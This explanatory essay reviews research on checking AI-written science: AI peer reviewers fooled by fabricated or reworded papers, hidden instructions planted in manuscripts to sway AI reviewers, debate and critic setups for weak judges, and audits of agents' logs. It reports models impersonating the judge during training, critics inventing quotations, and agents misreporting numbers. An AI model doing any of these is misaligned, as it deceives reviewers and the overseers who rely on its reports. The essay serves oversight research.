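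Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences require a senior reviewer's approval before accepting a flagged paper. This would stop reviewers from raising a concern and then ignoring it, but at o3's false-positive rate, senior reviewers would have to examine nearly half of all sound papers. Reviewers' concerns are only weakly linked to their scores, but the bigger problem is that the concerns do little to distinguish fabricated papers from sound ones.

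### What the panel's guarantee covers

*BadScientist* includes a mathematical guarantee about the panel, which its abstract calls "provably sound". The theorem assumes that each reviewer's score for a paper varies randomly around that reviewer's own average. In the simplest case, *M* reviewers score independently and equally variably, and the chance that the panel makes the wrong decision is at most

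exp(−*M*γ² / (2σ² + ⅔*R*γ))

σ² is the variance of one reviewer's score, *R* is the width of the scale, and γ is the distance between the acceptance threshold and the paper's correct score. The theorem defines the correct score as the average the same panel would give if it reviewed the paper endlessly. The formula therefore limits how often the panel's decision differs from the one its long-run average would give, and does not account for whether the paper's results are real.

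Suppose a fabricated paper's review scores would average 8 in the long run on a scale from 1 to 10, the acceptance threshold is 7, and each reviewer's score has a variance of 1. With three reviewers, the upper bound on the probability of a wrong decision is 69%, which guarantees very little. With 30 reviewers, it is 2.4%, so the panel is almost certain to accept the fabricated paper. Under the theorem, acceptance is the right decision because the paper's long-run average is above the threshold.

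Jiang and colleagues confirmed the bound on 5,000 simulated papers with known scores. The simulation tests the mathematics of averaging, but not whether a model can recognise a fabricated result.

### Rewriting real papers

The three reviewer models date from April 2025 and are now several generations old. Newer models are better at finding planted errors and may also catch more fabricated papers, but most tests of them as reviewers have used real papers with altered wording or hidden instructions.

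Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a language model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a process they call paper laundering. The model received each paper's source file and an AI review of it, then made all its changes in a single pass with no human oversight, for about $0.25 per paper. The researchers tried four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three AI reviewers (those two models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across the 24 combinations, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

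Even a small shift in score can matter because many papers score close to the threshold. In *BadScientist*, lowering the threshold by a third of a point let in another 15% to 18% of the papers. The reviewers there were different, so the same shift might have less effect elsewhere.

GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter for all three reviewers. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits earlier evidence that models favour text from their own family. But a GPT model's rewrite also raised Claude's scores, so an author can raise a paper's score without knowing which model will review it.

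A rewritten paper might deserve a higher score if it is clearer. Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewriter ran no new experiments and mostly changed the style, adding hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Most of the edits that went beyond style were new interpretations that the experiments did not support, so rewriting could add falsehoods to a sound paper while raising its score. However, the evidence for gaming comes from an analysis of the wording. Ratings from people who had read both versions would better show how much of the 0.45-point increase reflects clearer writing.

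The rewritten papers were also 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals were, on a measure of textual similarity. If sound and false papers converge on one style, reviewers have fewer differences by which to tell them apart. The number of papers compared is unclear, because Baumann and colleagues report 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers form only 1,770.

### Trying until a version works

Baumann and colleagues rewrote each paper once per condition. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, studied what happens when an author can revise a paper repeatedly. Their program, SCOPE-Fuzzer, rewrites only the abstract and obtains a new review score after each rewrite. If the score rises, the program builds on that rewrite. Otherwise, it tries a different approach.

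The program can choose among six ways to rewrite an abstract: more technical language, extra detail, stronger claims, a different order of points, an appeal to values such as safety, and an emphasis on how hard the work was. Automatic checks reject a rewrite that reads badly or changes the original meaning too much. In a small test, 21 respondents judged that the original and rewritten abstracts described the same core research in 89% of their answers.

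When Chen and colleagues used one fixed instruction for each approach, most AI reviewers lowered their scores on average. Earlier researchers had found the same and taken it as a sign of reliability. But the average included both increases and decreases. When the instruction was to exaggerate, a reviewing model called OpenReviewer tended to raise the scores of papers that had started below average and lower the rest.

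Chen and colleagues argue that chance cannot explain this split, because they set the reviewers to give the same score whenever they read the same text. But a repeatable score can still depend on chance details of wording. A paper whose original wording happened to lower its score will tend to gain from almost any rewording, and one whose wording happened to raise its score will tend to lose.

An author can exploit such accidents by trying several versions and keeping the best. The table covers three AI reviewing systems and 93 papers from ICLR 2024. Each figure is the percentage of papers whose best version so far scored higher than the original, minus the percentage whose best version so far scored lower.

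| Reviewer | SCOPE-Fuzzer, 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | Paraphrasing search, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | +15 | +39 | +58 | +42 |
| OpenReviewer | −6 | +24 | +46 | +35 |
| TreeReview | −4 | +23 | +51 | +29 |

After ten tries, SCOPE-Fuzzer had raised scores by an average of 0.7 to 0.9 points. The last column shows the results of a simpler method that looks for high-scoring paraphrases without using any of the six approaches. It achieved well over half of SCOPE-Fuzzer's result in each case, so much of the gain seems to come from having ten tries, which is consistent with the arithmetic of hidden retries. SCOPE-Fuzzer's better choice of changes helped further, although for OpenReviewer the difference in average score gain was small enough to be due to chance.

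A tester who tries only one fixed rewrite will miss many of these weaknesses. At least one of ten rewordings could raise the scores of some papers, and the fixed instructions missed between 53% and 76% of those papers. Chen and colleagues also report that the fixed instructions missed about nine in ten of the successful rewordings, but one attempt out of ten would miss roughly that many even if every attempt were equally likely to work.

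The three systems are specialised reviewers built on older or smaller models, so the numbers may not hold for the best current ones. The attack also started from real research and mostly tested whether presentation alone could change a score. Smaller edits may be enough to raise AI review scores. According to Baumann and colleagues' summary, *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this by swapping characters or substituting synonyms in carefully chosen parts of a paper.

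Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, compared AI-generated reviews of papers with and without flaws in the logic that connects results to conclusions. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews across the range of systems they tested.

Exaggeration was the most successful trick in *BadScientist*, yet a fixed instruction to exaggerate usually lowered scores in Chen and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that they changed only the abstract, so the rest of the paper still reported the original, weaker results, whereas the *BadScientist* agent invented tables to match its claims. This explanation is uncertain because the studies used different reviewers and papers, but it fits the evidence that checkers find contradictions more easily than omissions.

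### Hidden instructions

Some authors have hidden instructions in their manuscripts for AI reviewers to be positive, for example in white letters on a white page. ICLR 2026 classified this as research misconduct. Conferences generally let authors use AI to improve their writing, so rewriting a paper to please an AI reviewer is less risky for them.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. They used an altered font so that a person saw an ordinary notice while the model read an instruction to give only a positive review. With two of Google's Gemini 3 models, 63% to 71% of the papers that the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10 rose to at least 8 when the instruction was added, depending on the model and conference. The share was below 5% with GPT-5.4 and below 8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the Gemini models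 dates from May 2026, later than the other two, so a newer model is not necessarily more resistant.

GPT-5.4's resistance may also be narrower than it appears. Li and colleagues tested most models with a single instruction at the start of the paper. When they varied the wording and position for one Gemini model, both made a large difference, and the most effective wording almost completely controlled the result. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used 12 instructions and raised the overall score Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave by at least one point in 80% of cases.

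Zhao and colleagues also built a defence that splits a paper into short passages, finds those most similar to known malicious instructions, and asks a language model whether they are actually meant to influence the reviewer. On a test set in which half of the attacks were of kinds missing from its list of known instructions, it had 92.9% recall and no false positives. A language model that read whole papers caught every attack but also flagged every clean paper.

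Zhao and colleagues then tested the defence on 17 real papers with confirmed hidden instructions, and it caught all of them. With so few papers tested, it could still miss about one in six. The test also included only instructions that somebody had already discovered. Such a filter would not stop the fabricated papers in *BadScientist*, which contained no hidden instructions.

### People, files and consequences

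Jiang and colleagues left out human reviewers to isolate what the models could do, so their results cannot show whether people would have caught the fabricated papers. Baumann and colleagues report that human reviewers gave ICLR 2026 papers an average score of 4.3, compared with 6.1 from Claude and 7.3 from GPT. But a stricter reviewer may be just as bad at telling a false paper from a sound one. Human ratings also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI ratings did, as expected, since the conference uses human ratings to make those decisions.

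The reviewers in these experiments saw only the paper. The agent in *BadScientist* had no experimental code, logs or raw data, so it would have had to fabricate them if reviewers had asked. Jiang and colleagues recommend provenance checks, among other safeguards, and audits of AI-written papers test how well such checks work. A model that has the files may still miss what is wrong with them. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 82 research tasks designed to be easy for people but hard for agents. The best of 16 combinations of model and software completed 68.3% of all the tasks and 64.7% of those that required knowledge of a field, some of which involved judging whether data were valid.

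Real authors face risks that these tests did not include. An author caught inventing results could lose a job, which deters some people, and reviewers at many conferences can question authors before a decision. But a real author with a strong reason to cheat could also work much harder than the *BadScientist* agent, which had no information about its reviewers and never revised a paper in response to a review. Chen and colleagues used reviewers' scores to guide each revision, but only reworded the abstracts of real papers. An author who combined the two methods could invent new results after each rejection and change the whole paper to match.

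## Experiments with rival models arguing before a judge

The AI reviewers that accepted fabricated papers had only the author's side. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether also hearing from an opponent helps a judge who knows less than either debater. The judge is usually a weaker model or a layperson, standing in for an editor or manager who must evaluate work they could not have done themselves.

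### How the experiments work

Testers choose questions whose answers they know, and usually offer the judge one right and one wrong answer to each. In a debate, two models each defend one answer for a fixed number of rounds before the judge picks. In a consultancy, a single model defends an answer the tester assigns at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. A judge who learns nothing from the arguments would score 50% in either format.

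Consultancy is closer to everyday use of AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. But a model assigned its answer is wrong half the time, which a chatbot normally is not, so some researchers use open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer and then defends it. The model then resembles a producer who makes honest mistakes, whereas in assigned consultancy it resembles one who knowingly defends a false claim.

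Many studies also measure the judge's accuracy without any arguments, as a baseline. Consultancy, in which a model argues for only one side, can make a judge less accurate, so debate may outperform it merely by reducing accuracy less.

### Early gains from hidden evidence

The early experiments used questions about short stories. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long and the judge could not read them. The debaters could read them and show the judge quotations that the system certified as genuine. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found that judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy when skilled people argued. Many errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues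 then obtained gains with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

When the judge cannot read the story, an opponent can easily help by quoting evidence that a consultant left out. If the consultant quotes a character confessing to a theft, for example, the opponent can quote the next line, in which the character admits she was joking. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the story too, which suggests that part of the early gain came from supplying evidence rather than from testing arguments.

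In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the judge had access to the same information as the debaters, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently produce better results than the judge answering alone.

The manager in the battery case resembles the judge who cannot see the story, except that nobody verifies the quotations in her debate. A debater's invented log entry might therefore go undetected, although it would have been caught at once in the story experiments.

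### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, withheld no information from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a program for a coding problem or solved a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed. After further argument, the judge, a weaker model from the same developer, decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

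Each judge's score was its macro-F1, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones. Each F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the precision and *R* the recall of the judge's verdicts for that group. If 60 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 75% for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 37.5%.

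Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. When the judge was given a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better under consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the safer estimate.

Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic could point to an input that made the program fail, or to an example that the proposed rule did not fit. A judge can check such an objection without being able to solve the problem. On the coding problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did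 not produce the same gain.

A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added competition mathematics. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 as a percentage. In the "one critique" column, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
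| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

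One critique did about as well as a full debate. In the three pairings that first showed a gain, the two procedures led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A conference could therefore ask an independent model for a single critique and skip the rebuttals.

The mathematics results show why debate should also be compared with a judge that sees only the solution. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but the judge did just as well with the solution alone. The consultant's advocacy had misled the judge, and the critic in the debate roughly offset that effect. In the three original successes, debate beat the solution-only judge by 15 to 19 points.

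According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones if it is to help. Checking solutions better than it writes them is not enough, because that was true in all five original pairings and two of them failed. In those two, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than a point better.

The judge must also check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and found that the three successful judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of full debates. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and often just summarised the critic's objection as if it were a witness statement. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough on its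 own.

It is also unclear how much the successful judges contributed. After they saw the critic's opinion, their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. In the follow-up, the judge Qwen3.5-35B had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop may arise because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but the researchers suspect that the judge was largely "rubber stamping" the critic's view. If so, an organisation could use the critic's verdict alone, and a judge would offer little protection against a mistaken or dishonest critic.

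A commenter on the follow-up who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the setup was closer to an elaborate grading system than to a debate, since the critic was free to agree. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it rewards judges who accept and reject in balanced proportions. The researchers replied that plain accuracy had also risen in the three original successes, by 7.6 to 10.9 points. The objection about agreement still stands, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about critics who are rewarded for attacking.

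### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They made sure that roughly half of the judges held a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

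After debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). In a separate group that had a consultancy instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%), although confidence increased. The study collected 507 human judgments across all five of its experiments.

The final figure is uncertain because the group was so small. People guessing at random would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time. Debate finished nine points ahead of consultancy, but a gap that large between groups of 92 and 80 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence that debate improved people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that their final answers were better than guessing or consultancy would have produced. Domain experts had not checked the statements.

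Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, which could be due to chance.

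These judges could question the debaters, who cited source documents. That may help explain why final accuracy was higher than in Carro and colleagues' experiment, though the participants also started with more correct answers.

In the consultancy sessions, judges finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant defended it. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, judges rejected it only 37% of the time. About half of the judges who were initially right switched to the wrong answer after a consultant argued for it.

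Neither experiment tested whether people using the model are more accurate than the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an older model, GPT-3.5, on difficult questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could consult it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. In a larger experiment on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, 106 freelancers received answers from GPT-4 and checked them online. Checking made them more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

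### What 57.6% is worth as a safeguard

A 16-point rise is a large improvement, but a conference also needs to know how many false papers would still get through. The table applies three accuracies from the experiments to the conference with 50 false papers among 1,000, assuming its judges are equally accurate on false and sound papers.

| Judge | Accuracy | False papers accepted | Sound papers rejected | Chance that an accepted paper is false |
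|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person after a debate (Carro and colleagues) | 57.6% | 21 of 50 | 403 of 950 | 3.7% |
| Confidence-weighted vote (Carro and colleagues) | 65.3% | 17 of 50 | 330 of 950 | 2.7% |
| One person after a debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 70.1% | 15 of 50 | 284 of 950 | 2.2% |

At 57.6% accuracy, the check lowers the chance of falsehood in an accepted paper only from 5% to 3.7%, and the conference rejects over 400 sound papers. No conference would use such a check to decide which papers to accept. It would also work poorly as a first filter, since about 93% of the papers it rejected would be sound.

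Real editors should do better than the participants, whom the researchers chose partly for their mistaken beliefs. A judge's confidence is also some guide to accuracy. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of all judges.

In other respects the experiment made falsehoods easier to catch than they would be in real life. Every debate included a capable model that had been told to defend the truth, whereas a real critic has to discover that a claim is false. The debaters were also not told what the judge believed and could not practise on the judge. Carro and colleagues note that their results describe average performance, not performance on the claims that a determined adversary would choose.

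### Model judges and juries

Model judges gave far more correct answers before debate on Carro and colleagues' statements, probably because their training data contained the facts. Debate then made some judges more accurate and others less accurate.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
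| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Claude Sonnet 4's decline falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its accuracy also fell under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041), so neither kind of argument seems to have helped it.

On these 100 topics, asking most of the models directly would have been much more reliable than asking a person who had read a debate. That comparison is weak evidence about new research, because a model cannot have memorised an unpublished result. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people and ordinary model judges did about equally well after debate, at 70.1% and 69.8%. Models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

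Carro and colleagues got their best results with people when they used juries. When they combined individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). In groups that discussed the debate together, the discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

The researchers instructed some members of the model juries to start from a true general belief and others to start from a false one. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant gain, and seven copies did no better than three. Requiring the three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Members in the minority tended to yield to the majority, and those who were right yielded more often than those who were wrong (25.8% versus 17.7% when no consensus was required).

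In panels of seven that mixed models from several developers, by contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), and members in the minority changed their answers more often when they were wrong than when they were right. This fits the evidence that similar models share many of their errors. But the researchers also gave the members of mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so they cannot attribute these results to the mix of models alone.

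### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how well the judge could do without help. Judges who lacked the story or the background knowledge could learn a lot from a debate, while those who already knew nine answers in ten had little to gain. The small models Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B may have been too weak to assess the arguments at all. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not far weaker. They call this tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability, and because their human judges, who presumably faced the largest gap, did benefit.

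*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, studied how gaps in ability affect oversight by matching models of different ability in four games, including debate. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, better judges reached better verdicts, but better debaters were no more successful at deceiving them, as one would expect when both debaters improve together. For a given gap in ability, debate gave the overseer the highest success rate of the four games. But the overseer's success rate fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger, so debate that works with today's models may fail with later ones if the judge does not improve too.

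The effect of debate also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 gained over 15 points from debate when it judged puzzles, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points when it judged factual statements. The models differ, but so do the ways they could check the arguments. A judge can test an objection about a puzzle against the examples in front of it, but it cannot tell from a transcript whether American policy in the 1970s restricted supersonic flights or merely funded research into them.

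A judge without expertise can check some scientific claims but not others. If the judge has the files, they can look up whether the training and test data share cells, but if a critic merely calls an effect implausible, they can only decide whom to trust. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will expose hidden assumptions and confounding factors in experiments, but they have tested only tasks whose answers a program can check.

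### Training against the judge

None of the debaters in those experiments had been trained to persuade their judge. Such training gives a model thousands of attempts and rewards whatever persuades the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that it could make verdicts more accurate. Later experiments examined what the debaters learn.

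In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics. The model earned a reward whenever a weaker judge accepted its solution, and nobody told it the correct answer. Without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

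The researchers then trained a critic alongside it and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because someone training a model to do research usually has no answer key to use in deciding when to stop.

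The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Limiting the critic to 150 words restored the balance. Even with a limit, a critic facing a deliberately weakened judge invented quotations from the solution and accused the other model of misreading the question. An instruction to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because attacking them earned more reward. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to exploitation unless the rules restrain the players. They acknowledge that a word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Many flaws in experiments would be hard to explain to a non-specialist in 150 words.

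Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that debate training raised accuracy, but their critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. This may be partly because their model could already solve most of its problems before training, so the critic saw mostly correct solutions and could rarely win with an honest objection.

Rebuttals were useful here, although they added little in Elasky and colleagues' tests. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, letting the proposer answer the critic kept verdicts more accurate for longer. A critic that has learned to bluff gives the proposer much more to rebut than an untrained critic that is free to agree.

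It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and criticisms and keeping those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, selecting solutions made them less accurate on some tasks even as the judge accepted more of them. Adding a critic without such selection generally improved accuracy, and selecting the most effective criticisms brought no significant further gain. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary trials that a fixed critic was no better than having no critic.

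The limited pressure on the producer may explain this. Arcadia Alignment chose the best of at most 20 solutions to each question and used only 28 questions in its main experiment, whereas training lets a model reuse a trick it learned on one question to answer others. Its researchers suggest that a trained critic may become useful only once the producer has learned to beat the fixed one.

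## Audits that trace an AI agent's claims to its code and logs

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a critic learned to invent quotations when it faced a weakened judge. A judge who can open the files can check them instead of taking either side's word. A provenance audit looks for the run, data and code behind each claim in a paper, and repeats the run where possible. AI agents are easier to audit than most human researchers because they work entirely on a computer and can leave a file for almost everything they do.

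### From claim to verdict

Suppose the battery agent writes that its model had a mean error of 2.1% on test cells, averaged over five runs. An auditor lists the metric, data, number of runs and value in this claim. She then looks for the output of five runs, reads the code to check that it measures error on test cells, and reruns it. The claim is supported if the outputs, code and rerun all match it. It is contradicted if the logs show only three runs, or if a faithful rerun gives 11%. If the cell data are missing, the verdict is undetermined.

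A rerun can give a different number without contradicting the claim. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose report gave an image-quality score of 32.24. The paper's automated auditor, ReAgent, got 30.66, but it could run only the final stage of the work because the file that should have held the trained model was a web page saved under the model's name. ReAgent returned the verdict "blocked" rather than "mismatched".

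### 135 papers on open problems

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents attempted all 15. For each problem, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, worked without a time limit, and submitted a new paper with its own code and logs.

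OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 submissions at three gates. It checked whether the paper matched the recorded work (integrity), whether all the required files were there (completeness), and whether the results met the scientist's standard. A submission had to satisfy every criterion in a gate to pass it. Twenty-one submissions passed the integrity gate, one passed the completeness gate, and none passed the last.

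The 21 papers that passed came from only three agents: 11 from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 did not match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 described work the agent had not completed. Many had more than one of these faults. Only two presented a hard-coded result as a computed one.

The agents' instructions included the integrity rules, one of which was that every number must trace to a log entry. Many agents broke the rules in small ways. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who re-analysed the judge's verdicts, cite one paper that reported 400 training epochs (passes through the data) when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Submissions failed criteria that compared the paper with the code 52% of the time, but failed criteria meant to catch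 hard-coded values 1% of the time. If satisfying 90% of the integrity criteria had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed, all from the same three agents.

Lee and colleagues also compared the judge with the scientists, who each read three of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and the judge agreed with all of them. This is good evidence that the judge detects the problems that scientists notice. But because the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it cannot show how often the judge wrongly fails sound papers. Lee and colleagues also did not ask the scientists to check the logs that the integrity gate depends on.

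### A real number in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace individual numbers because the benchmark's files are public. Of the 256 numbers they labelled by hand, 211 were results rather than settings, and 53 of those results lacked support. They found that 47 of the 53 (89%) were misattributed. They found no source for the other six, but this does not prove fabrication, since an agent may have computed a value and never saved it. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, and correcting for this lowers the misattributed share to 81%.

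Some of the misattributed numbers were assigned to a closely related statistic, such as a standard deviation reported as a mean or one run's score reported as an average. One paper credited a new method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but the only 1.57 in the files was a step's running time in seconds.

Finding a reported value in an agent's files is weak evidence that the value is supported, because the files contain so many numbers. The obvious automatic check, searching the files for the value, accepted 87% of unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. When the researchers altered each reported value slightly so that it was certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files.

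Their own program also looks at the words around the number. It collects the words near the claim in the paper and the words that label each matching entry in the result files, and calculates

score = shared words / √(different words in either × words in the claim)

The program then repeats the calculation for ten decoys, which are nearby values with the same surrounding words. It certifies the claim only if the score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. In one paper, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The best match was 0.87487, under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. Decoys such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 scored lower, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported an error of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the program did not certify the number. The human labels matched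 both decisions.

The decoys guard against coincidental matches, but comparing words only partly protects against misattribution. Suppose the battery agent's only result file contains 0.021 under "train_error_mean" and 0.064 under "test_error_mean", and its paper gives the "mean error on test cells" as 2.1%. The claim has four relevant words (mean, error, test, cells). It shares two of them with the training label, and the claim and label together contain five different words, so the score is 2/√(5 × 4), or 0.45. No decoy matches anything in the file, so the program certifies a training error as a test error. The correct label would have scored 0.75, but the program never scores it because its value does not match the claim.

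The table compares three methods on the 211 labelled results. The language model was Claude Opus 5.5, which received the claim and the three best-matching entries.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 | 50 |
| Context-and-decoy program | 78 | 7 |
| Language model | about 150 | 19 |

The program and the language model complement each other. Of the claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were supported.

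The program certifies only about 23% of results, although most of the rest are properly supported. The researchers examined 37 supported numbers that the program had missed. In 13 cases, it had found the right entry but scored it just too low to certify, typically because the sentence listed several results at once. In 18, another entry with the same value had scored higher. Neither problem is a flaw in the science, so uncertified numbers should be checked by a person and not counted against the author.

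The judge found that Opus 5.5 satisfied over 90% of the integrity criteria, but the program could certify only 14% of its numbers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper, mostly to headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported those results correctly and was less careful with other numbers, though they would need more labelled examples to confirm this. A producer who knew which numbers the judge checks could deliberately report only those correctly.

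### Two judges, different pass rates

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions using the official instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, had passed six. Opus 5.5 passed seven that Astra had failed, and failed one that Astra had passed. Nobody checked the disputed criteria by hand, so we do not know which judge was more accurate. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to the files, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

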